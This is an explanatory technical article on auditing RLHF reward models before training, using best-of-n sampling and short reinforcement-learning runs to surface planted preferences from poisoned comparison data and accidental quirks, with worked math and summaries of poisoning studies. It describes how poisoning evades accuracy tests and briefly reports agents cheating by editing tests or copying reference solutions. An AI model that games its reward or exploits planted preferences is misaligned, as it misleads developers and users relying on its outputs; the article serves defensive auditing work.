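# Auditing a reward model by optimizing against it before training

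## Reward models, planted preferences and the idea of the audit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A separate model, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The reward model stands in for the human judges because the language model writes too many answers during training for people to read them all.

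The language model therefore ends up producing whatever the reward model scores highly, which may not be what people wanted. The comparisons might have happened to favour long answers, or someone might have secretly added comparisons that favour a brand. A developer can look for either fault before the main training run by using a small amount of compute to optimize some outputs for high scores, then reading the top-scoring ones for phrases, names or other content that keeps recurring. This exercise is called an audit, and the reward model being inspected is called the candidate reward model.

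### From comparisons to scores

A reward model usually begins as a language model. Developers attach a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of a text into one number, the design that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives as standard. Call that number r(x, y), the score of answer y to prompt x. To connect scores with human choices, developers use a formula from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 work on ranking things by paired comparison. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂:

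$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win a comparison. A one-point lead gives a 73% chance of winning, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Only the gap matters, because adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities. A score of 5 therefore has no meaning by itself and cannot be compared with a 5 from another reward model.

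Each training example consists of a prompt, the answer that a person chose (y_c) and the answer that the person rejected (y_r). The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the choice the person actually made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two answers have equal scores, 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by one point, and 1.31 when it trails by one. Training lowers the average loss over all the comparisons. The formula doesn't include the reason a person chose one answer over the other. If answers with a particular phrase win often enough in the data, scoring the phrase higher lowers the loss, so training will raise its score whether or not the phrase has anything to do with quality.

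### From scores to a trained policy

The policy is the language model that produces the answers. It normally starts as a supervised fine-tuned model, which is a pretrained language model that developers have trained further to imitate example answers. Later developers followed the training method OpenAI used for InstructGPT. According to the textbook, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples for the supervised stage, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

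Reinforcement learning could simply maximize the score. The trouble, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, is that the policy may then exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the starting policy π₀:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

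The second expression, averaged over prompts, is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far the optimized policy has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over the answers the new policy writes, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Identical policies are 0 nats apart. A policy that used to mention a certain company in 1 answer in 1,000, and now mentions it in every answer but is otherwise unchanged, has moved by log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. The number β sets the penalty per nat.

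Optimizing answers against a reward model improves them at first, but moving too far from the original model makes them worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, optimized answers against the smaller models, and rescored the results with the large one. The large model's score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept climbing. Overoptimization means raising the reward model's score past the point where real quality stops improving. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) restates the finding for a fixed KL budget K, which limits how far the optimized model can move from the original. Real quality grows roughly as √K up to some budget K\* and then declines.

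Developers now run many more training stages than InstructGPT used, and much of the reinforcement learning replaces the learned score with automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Developers also still use reward models built from preferences. For example, the last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mixes both kinds of reward. The kind of audit described here concerns the learned scores.

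### What an accuracy test can miss

Developers usually test a reward model by its clean accuracy, which is how often it picks the human-preferred answer on ordinary pairs held out of training. The benchmark *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains. Most have one right answer among four, so random guessing scores 25%. The best of more than 100 reward models averaged 84.1. These scores correlated well with results when the reward model just had to choose among existing answers. They were only a helpful signal for reinforcement learning, because the outcome also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family of models.

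A planted preference is one that an attacker has put into a reward model through its training data, so that the model scores particular content higher. A trigger is a string or feature that activates a planted preference.

Suppose the planted preference is for an invented airline, Norvane, which appears in 2 of the 2,000 pairs in the test set. Before the attack, the reward model ranked 1,440 pairs correctly, for a clean accuracy of 72%. If the planted preference is strong enough to make the model get both Norvane pairs wrong, accuracy drops to 71.9%. A larger reward bonus (b, the amount by which the content raises the score) can't lower it further, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, not by how much. Sampling error with 2,000 test pairs is about one percentage point either way, ten times the size of this drop. In pairs where people preferred the Norvane answer anyway,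 the planted preference doesn't lower accuracy at all.

Experiments are consistent with the arithmetic. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) planted preferences for named entities. Clean accuracy on one dataset averaged 71.8%, the same as before, but the reward models ranked the planted content above the human-preferred answer in 80% to 95% of comparisons. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) used a trigger in the prompt and found that clean accuracy also held steady, even after they altered 10% of the training data.

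### Optimizing, and the four steps

Test pairs come from the starting policy or from whatever collection the developers used, but training moves the policy away from answers like these. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat this shift as the cause of overoptimization. The reward model learns the scores that best fit comparisons between the starting policy's answers. Those scores are generally not the best fit for the answers the policy writes later in training, and even unlimited comparisons between the starting policy's answers would not fix this. When the researchers reweighted the original comparisons to resemble the current policy's answers and refitted the reward model, the final policies improved on both a summarization task and a chatbot task, which supports their diagnosis. For the same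 reason, more test pairs from the original source would do little to help an auditor.

With planted content, the drift is worse than a loss of accuracy because training moves the policy directly toward the bonus. The exact solution to the penalized objective above multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. If answers with and without the planted content score alike apart from a bonus b, the odds of that content grow by a factor of e^(b/β). Suppose the unoptimized policy mentions Norvane at a base rate of p = 1 in 1,000 and the bonus is one point. With β = 0.2, the odds grow by a factor of about 148, and the airline ends up in roughly 13% of answers. With β = 0.1, it ends up in about 96%. Real runs move toward the exact solution but stop short of it. An auditor who optimizes a little against the reward model before training makes the same content common enough to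 notice.

The audit has four steps:

1. Optimize outputs against the candidate on a small budget. The auditor holds the reward model fixed and looks for high-scoring answers to a varied set of prompts. One way is to draw many answers and keep the best. Others are a short reinforcement-learning run and a direct search over text. The budget may be a number of samples, a number of training steps or a limit on KL divergence.
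2. Collect the winners, meaning the top-scoring outputs, and keep ordinary outputs of the unoptimized policy for the same prompts beside them. The ordinary outputs supply the base rate. Without it nobody can tell whether a phrase that appears in a fifth of the winners is unusual.
3. Look for recurring content. Unrelated prompts help here. A good answer about baking bread and a good answer about tax law have little in common beyond style, so a company name that turns up in both needs an explanation.
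4. Confirm each suspect. The auditor takes answers that differ in the suspect content and as little else as possible, and checks whether the candidate gives the version with the content a higher score.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) includes the kind of test that step four calls for. The researchers took 1,000 prompts that had not been used to train the reward model and had a language model write two answers to each, one with the word "AI" and one without. The reward model under test gave the answers with "AI" an average score of 5.84, compared with 5.23 for the others, and ranked them higher in 76.9% of pairs. Four reward models from outside the experiment more often ranked the answers without the word higher.

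The same work shows why steps three and four can disagree. During best-of-n sampling (drawing n answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score), all four outside reward models gave higher average scores to answers with the keyword, although the paired test had found no preference for it. Presumably the keyword tended to appear alongside something else that they scored highly. Content that recurs among the winning answers is therefore suspect, but only the controlled comparison shows whether the content itself affects the score.

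### Accidental quirks and planted preferences

An audit can aim to find accidental quirks or planted preferences. Accidental quirks arise when the comparisons, or the people who made them, were biased in a way nobody intended. Most published work concerns these quirks, and a method that finds them may fail to find planted preferences.

Accidental quirks are common even in strong reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the leader on RewardBench 2, and found length biases in all of them. The oldest design favoured wordy answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that bias, tended to rank concise wrong answers above wordy correct ones. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. The researchers also found biases toward agreeing with the user, the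 styles of particular language models and certain positions in a list of answers.

Quirks like these concern general features of writing, so researchers can list them in advance and test for each. Many remedies depend on such a list. According to *BiasReducer* (2026), methods that edit a reward model without retraining it usually need someone to name the bias first, and its own method chooses corrections for each dataset from a set of predefined attributes. No such list will include an attacker's planted preference for a particular airline.

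*RewardExplainer* (2026) depends less on suspecting a particular bias beforehand. It sampled 50 pairs of answers that a reward model had scored, generated possible explanations for the scores, filtered these by editing the answers, and arrived at six likely biases. This is a sensible way to find a habit that shows up in many answers, but 50 pairs contain only 100 answers. If Norvane appears in 1 answer in 1,000, the chance of seeing it at all in that sample is about 10%.

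The closest published work to the audit is *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), which also optimizes against a reward model. It trains a policy, called the Hacker, to find exploits in a frozen reward model, and a second component, the Auditor, to recognize them from the reward model's internal representations. During the main training run, the Auditor withholds reward from answers that look like exploits. The method targets accidental flaws and produces an automatic filter, whereas the audit described here gives a person a list of suspect content to read.

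The two aims are harder to separate when the preference is narrow. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a reward signal meant to encourage a playful style had favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin", which the company discovered only after release. This preference was accidental, but it was as specific as any an attacker might choose. If an audit had turned up high-scoring answers full of goblins, they would have exposed the bonus but not whether anyone had intended it. To find that out, the developer would have to examine the comparisons and who supplied them.

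## Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling takes the least compute of any way to optimize against a reward model because it requires no training. Developers also use it to get better answers from finished chatbots, so researchers have worked out much of its mathematics. It is limited as an audit because it can only choose among answers the language model happens to write.

### The procedure

1. Choose prompts. A few hundred to a few thousand will do, spread over many subjects.
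2. Draw n answers to each prompt from one language model, the sampling model, using the same settings throughout. Each draw is independent of the others.
3. Score every answer with the candidate.
4. Keep the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. These are the winners.

The auditor should store the losing answers as well. With 1,000 prompts and n = 32, all 32,000 answers together are a fair sample of what the sampling model ordinarily writes, so the auditor can use them to estimate the base rate p. The auditor can also use the stored scores to find the winners for any smaller n without generating new text, and rescoring the same answers with another reward model takes little compute.

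Step four compares scores only within a prompt, so the auditor doesn't need to put scores from different prompts on a common scale. If the candidate gives low scores to everything about tax law, the auditor still gets a top-scoring response for each tax-law prompt.

### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Best-of-n sampling does not change the language model's weights, but the answers it selects follow a different distribution from the model's ordinary answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that one can measure the KL divergence between the two distributions just as one would for a trained policy.

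Give each possible answer to a prompt a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the sampling model's answers that score below it. An ordinary answer is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so the winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the winners:

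$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to about 2.5 nats for n = 32 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Once n is large, each doubling adds only about 0.7 nats, so moving 10 nats would take roughly 60,000 draws per prompt.

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two possible outputs, each with probability one half. As n grows, the winner becomes almost certain to be the better output, so the shift never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing.

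The bound is tight when every answer is improbable. If no answer has a probability above δ, the bound overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ, which is 0.002 nats for n = 32 and δ of one in a million. Answers of a paragraph or more are usually improbable enough. When asked for the capital of France, though, the model writes nearly the same thing every time, so the bound is loose and the 32 draws contain little to choose between. The same number of draws therefore produces more optimization on open-ended prompts.

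Beirami and colleagues also derive the probability of each answer under best-of-n. Their expression implies that no answer can become more than n times as probable as it was. They mention a variant, blockwise best-of-n, that selects among partial continuations as the answer grows. It generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with about a tenth of the draws.

### The detection limit

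Take the invented airline Norvane again. A winner can mention Norvane only if at least one of the n draws did. If the sampling model mentions it at a base rate of p, all n draws leave it out with probability (1−p)ⁿ. So, whatever the reward model's preferences,

$$\text{rate among winners} \le 1-(1-p)^n$$

| Base rate p | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.9% | 27.5% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
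| 0.1% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.32% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

For rare content, the expected share of winners that contain it is at most about n times p, where n is the number of draws per prompt and p is the base rate. At a base rate of 0.01%, an audit with 2,000 prompts and 32 draws each could expect at most about six winners that mention Norvane, even if the reward model scored every response with the name above all others.

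A realistic bonus doesn't reach the ceiling, because an answer that mentions Norvane still has to outscore the other answers to the same prompt. How often it does depends on the size of the bonus b compared with the ordinary spread of scores. Suppose that the scores of answers to one prompt follow a normal distribution, and that the name shifts them upward by b standard deviations without changing anything else. With b = 1, an answer containing the name outscores a randomly chosen ordinary one 76% of the time. With b = 2 the figure is 92%, and with b = 3 it is 98%. For n = 32, the share of winners that contain the name works out as follows:

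| Base rate p | No bonus | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5.3% | 14% | 23% | 27.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.55% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.055% | 0.15% | 0.26% | 0.32% |

A bonus of one standard deviation gets about a fifth of the way to the ceiling, and a bonus of two gets about halfway. Increasing n helps less than the higher ceiling would imply, because the best ordinary answer also scores higher. The best of 32 ordinary answers typically scores about two standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,000 scores more than three above. At n = 1,000 and p = 0.01%, the ceiling is 9.5%, but a bonus of one standard deviation yields only 0.17% and a bonus of two yields 1.2%.

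Even a small share of the winners can be good evidence if the auditor knows which name to search for. With 2,000 prompts, 32 draws and a base rate of 0.1%, about 64 of the 64,000 answers mention Norvane. About two of those would win without a bonus, compared with about 31 with b = 2. But an auditor would struggle to notice 31 mentions of an unfamiliar airline among 2,000 winners if nobody had suggested looking for airlines.

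### What happened in Best-of-Venom

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner et al., 2024) reports how best-of-n sampling affected 24 separate planted preferences. Baumgärtner and colleagues planted either praise or criticism of six names (Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell) in two public preference datasets. HH-RLHF contains conversations with an assistant, and SHP contains Reddit questions and answers, with preferences taken from users' votes. The planted comparisons made up 4.6% of HH-RLHF and 1% of SHP. Clean accuracy stayed at 71.8% on HH-RLHF and barely changed on SHP (72.7%, against 72.6% without the planted data).

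The policy was an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's FLAN-T5, and the reward model was a 3-billion-parameter version. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote 32 answers to every prompt, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on the winners. This retraining turns one round's winners into the next round's ordinary answers, which raises the base rate each time.

A preference counted as transferred if the policy produced the planted content increasingly often and in at least 10% of cases after the third round. That happened in 18 of the 24 combinations. The results were uneven, as a few individual cases show. The first column of numbers gives how often the reward model ranked the planted answer above the human-preferred one, and the remaining columns give how often the policy mentioned the name in any tone.

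| Dataset | Planted content | Planted answer ranked higher | Start | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Praise of Pfizer | 94.1% | 12.2% | 74.9% | 100% |
| HH-RLHF | Criticism of Antifa | 82.8% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 58.6% |
| HH-RLHF | Criticism of Pfizer | 77.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| SHP | Praise of Coca-Cola | 94.0% | 3.9% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| SHP | Criticism of Shell | 91.6% | 6.5% | 8.0% | 3.8% |

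After one round, 74.9% of answers named Pfizer and 72.6% gave it the planted praise, which an auditor could hardly have missed. Praise of Coca-Cola on SHP would have been easy to miss, although the reward model ranked the planted answers higher just as often.

The Coca-Cola result also differs from what the detection limit predicts. At a base rate of 3.9%, up to 72% of the winners from 32 draws could contain the name, so a shortage of mentions can't be the main explanation. A plausible explanation is that the preference for the name was weaker than 94% suggests. Another language model, PaLM 2, wrote the planted answers, and a reward model trained on clean SHP data already ranked such answers above the human-preferred ones 64.7% of the time. On HH-RLHF the corresponding figure was 22.2%. Some of the 94% was probably due to a preference for PaLM 2's writing style.

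Baumgärtner and colleagues identify two thresholds. A combination always succeeded when the starting policy produced the content, in the intended tone, in more than 5.3% of answers. All but one of the successful combinations had a reward model that ranked the planted answers above the human-preferred ones at least 82.8% of the time. The exception was criticism of Coca-Cola on HH-RLHF, which reached 11.2% of answers although the reward model ranked the planted answers higher only 71.4% of the time.

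Neither number is a reliable safety threshold, because both are limits observed in 24 cases from one family of models. Criticism of Antifa on HH-RLHF started at 1.9% in the intended tone, well below 5.3%, and reached 55.7%. Three of the six failures had reward models above 82.8%, so a candidate can have a strong planted preference that several rounds of best-of-n barely bring out.

It is unclear what the starting rates measure. The paper's analysis treats them as the share of the starting policy's samples that contain the content, but a caption describes the same series as the share among top-ranked answers. If the analysis is right, 12.2% is the base rate for Pfizer. If the caption is right, 12.2% is already the result of choosing the best of 32, and an auditor who did one round of best-of-32 sampling without retraining would have seen 12.2%, not 74.9%.

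#### The starting policy was poisoned too

The base rates make the method look more effective than it would be with an ordinary policy. Before the first round, the researchers fine-tuned the policy on the preferred answers from the same datasets, including the planted ones, which made up 2.3% of the examples for HH-RLHF and 5.1% for SHP. The policy had therefore learned to mention Pfizer in answers to unrelated questions before the reward model influenced it. An ordinary policy would do so much less often. If it mentioned Pfizer in 0.01% of its answers, the best of 32 would contain the name at most 0.32% of the time, however strongly the reward model preferred it.

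Repeated rounds can make up for some of this. Under the normal-distribution model above, with b = 2 and a policy that exactly reproduces the winners' rate after each retraining, a base rate of 0.01% grows to 0.15%, then 2.4%, then about 30%. A single pass with the same 96 draws per prompt couldn't exceed 1%. The stalled cases on SHP show that real growth can fall far short of this calculation.

To separate the reward model's influence from the policy's, Baumgärtner and colleagues also rescored the poisoned policy's answers with a reward model trained only on clean data. In the early stages, the clean reward model picked few answers with the planted content, even though the draws included them and the poisoned reward model ranked them highest. The clean model's top picks contained the content only once most of the draws did. Both reward models scored the same text, so the difference between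 their picks came from the reward models, not the policy. This is the simplest argument for checking a candidate against a second reward model.

To defend against poisoning, the researchers recommend taking the data for the reward model and the data for supervised fine-tuning from different sources. This is good advice, but it makes a poisoned reward model harder to audit. A clean policy rarely writes the planted content, so auditors have fewer chances to see what the reward model rewards.

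The reward models' preference also spread to similar names. When the researchers replaced each planted name with a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca-Cola or Merck for Pfizer, the reward models still ranked the altered answer above the human-preferred one 63.8% of the time on HH-RLHF, compared with 87.8% for the planted name. This helps the auditor, because grouping winners by type of content, such as all soft-drink companies, may give a higher base rate than counting the planted name alone.

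### Choosing the sampling model, the settings and the prompts

Raising p is the most useful thing an auditor can do, because p limits how well best-of-n can perform. More generally, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds on best-of-n's performance that depend on coverage, meaning how much probability the sampling model already gives to the highest-scoring answers. If the model gives them none, no number of draws will find them.

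The natural model to sample from is the policy that the main training run will start from, because training will amplify that policy's base rates. Other models can be sampled as well. Suppose one model in four mentions Norvane in 1% of its answers and the other three never do. If all 32 draws come from one of those three, no winner will contain the name, but with eight draws from each of the four, up to 7.7% of winners can.

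An auditor who has the candidate's training comparisons can also fine-tune a throwaway policy on the preferred answers. *Best-of-Venom* did this for other reasons. Anything that recurs in those answers, planted or not, then becomes more common in the samples. The auditor should measure the base rate on the same throwaway policy, or the winners will look suspicious merely because the policy is unusual.

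The choice of sampling model seems to matter less for faults that don't depend on rare content. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model's accuracy better predicts its later performance when the test answers come from the model that developers will optimize. Across four sampling models, the rank correlation between accuracy and best-of-n results ranged from 0.64 to 0.70, and it was lowest when the answers came from the model to be optimized.

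Temperature changes p directly. When a language model picks the next token (a word or part of a word), it raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales, where T is the temperature. Suppose that at some point in an answer the most likely token has a probability of 50% and the token that begins "Norvane" has 0.1%, a ratio of 500 to 1. The ratio becomes about 7,200 to 1 at T = 0.7 and about 120 to 1 at T = 1.3. A low temperature, which makes a chatbot more reliable, can therefore remove the content an auditor is looking for. High temperatures also produce rambling text, which a reward model will tend to score poorly, so the name may appear more often but in answers that best-of-n doesn't select. Drawing some answers at each of several temperatures is a reasonable compromise.

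Truncation is worse than low temperature. *Best-of-Venom* sampled at T = 1.0 but restricted every choice to the 40 most likely tokens, a common setting. If the first token of a name is never among those 40, the name's base rate is zero, and best-of-n can't produce it at any n. An audit has no reason to restrict sampling this way.

Prompts affect p in a different way. A question about flights is far more likely than one about bread to produce an answer that mentions an airline, but the mention is also far less suspicious. A broad set of prompts with a minority on commercially or politically sensitive subjects includes some where p is higher and some where a mention would be more suspicious. Breadth also matters for accidental faults, because prompts from one kind of task reveal little about another. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n results on mathematics prompts had a correlation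 of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics questions, and between 0.24 and 0.34 with accuracy in the other four categories.

### Reward hacking as n grows

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task well. Developers who use best-of-n to improve answers try to avoid reward hacking, and their research shows how many samples it takes before a reward model's flaws begin to determine which answers are selected.

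Best-of-n sampling can lower answer quality even when n is small. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which quality fell once n exceeded 16. A quarter of the preference labels in that experiment were wrong, which is about the rate at which human annotators disagree. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, drawing more answers makes it more likely that the top score is an overestimate.

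Khalaf and colleagues also prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of the winning answers changes direction at most once as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the peak in the third case the hacking threshold, and offer a method for finding it so that developers can stop there. The reward model's flaws show most clearly in answers beyond the threshold, so an auditor should choose n well above the value developers would use for a product.

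For the same reason, an audit should leave out the remedies developed for best-of-n. Aminian and colleagues study a softened version that picks among the n answers at random, favouring high scores, and find that it reduces overoptimization when the reward model is poor. Yu, Wu and Block, in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), train a second model to recognize typical answers and lower the scores of atypical ones. Both methods could improve a deployed system, but they could also hide a planted preference from an auditor. For example, one of the planted answers in *Best-of-Venom* is about facial wrinkles and ends with praise for Coca-Cola, and the second method would lower the score of that kind of atypical answer.

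High winning scores are not reassuring either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) drew up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which corresponds to 5 nats by the formula above, and compared three reward models. A standard reward model, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, scored its own winners higher than the other two scored theirs, but a separate, stronger reward model, standing in for human judgement, gave those winners the lowest scores of the three sets.

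Drawing more samples doesn't always increase hacking. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) applied best-of-n to agents, language models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. At each turn, a selector model chose among several proposed actions. A judge model then looked for cheating, such as editing the tests or copying the reference solution, and found it in only 17 of 2,300 successful attempts. No best-of-n setting differed significantly from its baseline. In one of those 17 attempts, though, the selector had chosen the shortcut. The result is only limited reassurance about reward models, since nobody had planted a preference in the selector. It does fit the detection limit, because selection can amplify very little when a policy almost never proposes a shortcut.

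### How well best-of-n predicts full training

An audit is useful only if its results, including a failure to find problems, are informative about the main training run. Published comparisons of best-of-n with full training measure general answer quality, and the two agree only partly on that measure.

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different proportions of flipped labels. They treated each in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, then optimized the same policy against each, once with best-of-n and once with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. A substitute's accuracy predicted how much quality the policy would lose, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. The most predictive test pairs for best-of-n were those whose better answer was of middling quality, while for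 PPO they were those whose better answer was near the top. The researchers attribute this difference to PPO optimizing harder, which makes errors matter most among answers that ordinary sampling seldom reaches.

The benchmark results of Malik and colleagues show a clearer difference between best-of-n and PPO. When 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 answers, the results had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' benchmark scores. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, however, those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. The exceptions were the mismatched model families already mentioned and reward models whose training prompts differed from those used in PPO. These produced much worse policies, even though best-of-n results had not revealed a problem. Best-of-n uses the reward model only to choose among finished answers, so it doesn't test whether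 the scores are a good guide for changing the policy.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, yet can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score doesn't change which answers win, while reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between scores.

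This can make the audit badly misleading for a planted preference. Suppose that mentioning Norvane adds half a point to an answer's score, that scores for a given prompt have a standard deviation of one point, and that the policy mentions Norvane in 1 answer in 1,000. With 32 draws, Norvane appears in about 0.26% of winners, or about five in an audit of 2,000 prompts. Now suppose the main run uses a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the value in Malik and colleagues' main PPO experiments. The exact solution to the training objective multiplies the odds of a mention by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and puts Norvane in roughly 96% of answers. A real run would stop short of that, but even one that stopped far short could leave the airline in far more answers than the audit suggested.

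## Small reinforcement-learning runs

A short reinforcement-learning run changes the policy instead of choosing among its answers. If the candidate rewards some piece of content, the policy writes it more often with each batch. This compounding lets the run exceed the limit on best-of-n sampling. But it starts only after the policy has written the content at least once, and a short run gives it few chances to do so.

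### Setting up the run

The run is a cheap imitation of the main one, with a policy that the auditor throws away afterwards.

1. Take a small language model, ideally a smaller relative of the main policy, and a broad set of prompts.
2. Train it for a few hundred updates while holding the candidate fixed. At each update the policy writes a batch of answers, the candidate scores them, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring answers more probable. The usual algorithms are PPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which draws several answers to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average.
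3. Set the KL penalty lower than in the main run, so that the policy can move a long way in a few updates.
4. Save a checkpoint every 20 updates or so, and keep every answer the policy writes during training along with its score.
5. Count words, names and phrases at each checkpoint, and compare the counts with those of the starting policy.

Counting how often a name appears at each checkpoint separates a habit of the policy from a preference of the reward model. A name that is common at the first checkpoint and stays common is weak evidence about the reward model, but one that becomes more common as the score rises may be something the reward model favours. OpenAI used a similar method to trace its models' mentions of goblins. Its researchers tracked how often the creature words appeared during training and compared answers to the same task with and without them. The reward for a playful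 personality favoured the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

### What the penalized objective converges to

As before, the policy π starts from π₀ and maximizes the average score minus the KL penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that without the KL penalty, the best policy would write only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, even if the reward model were perfect. In practice, the text becomes repetitive and less fluent. An auditor who sets β, the penalty's weight, too low will therefore see recurring phrases that have nothing to do with a planted preference.

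With the penalty, the best policy reweights the answers that the starting policy could already write:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets it out line by line. Writing both terms of the objective as one average gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

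The term β log Z is the same for every policy. The divergence from π\* is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so no policy can do better than π\*.

To find what happens to a planted name, add up π\* over the answers that contain it and divide by the total for the answers that don't:

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{with the name}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{without it}\big]}$$

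Here p is the base rate and p\* is the rate under the best policy. If the name adds a bonus b and the scores are otherwise alike, the last fraction is e^(b/β). The table compares the result with the most that best-of-32 could achieve.

| Base rate p | Best of 32, at most | Optimum, b/β = 5 | Optimum, b/β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27.5% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 3.2% | 13% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 0.32% | 1.5% | 69% |
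| 0.0001% | 0.003% | 0.015% | 2.2% |

Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as probable. Raising the name's rate from 0.01% to 69% would take about 11,600 draws per prompt, even if answers with the name always scored highest. The reinforcement-learning multiplier e^(b/β) has no such cap. Halving the penalty weight β squares the multiplier, so the auditor wants a weak penalty. In *Alignment Tampering*, answers with the word "AI" had a 0.61-point advantage, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 450 at β = 0.1.

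These figures are for the optimum, which a short run will not reach. One reason is that PPO and GRPO optimize approximations of the objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out. The larger reason is that the optimum is far from the starting policy. Suppose the scores of the starting policy's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. At β = 0.2, the typical answer under π\* scores five standard deviations above the starting average, a level that about 1 in 3.5 million of the starting policy's answers would reach. The KL divergence of π\* from the starting policy is 12.5 nats.

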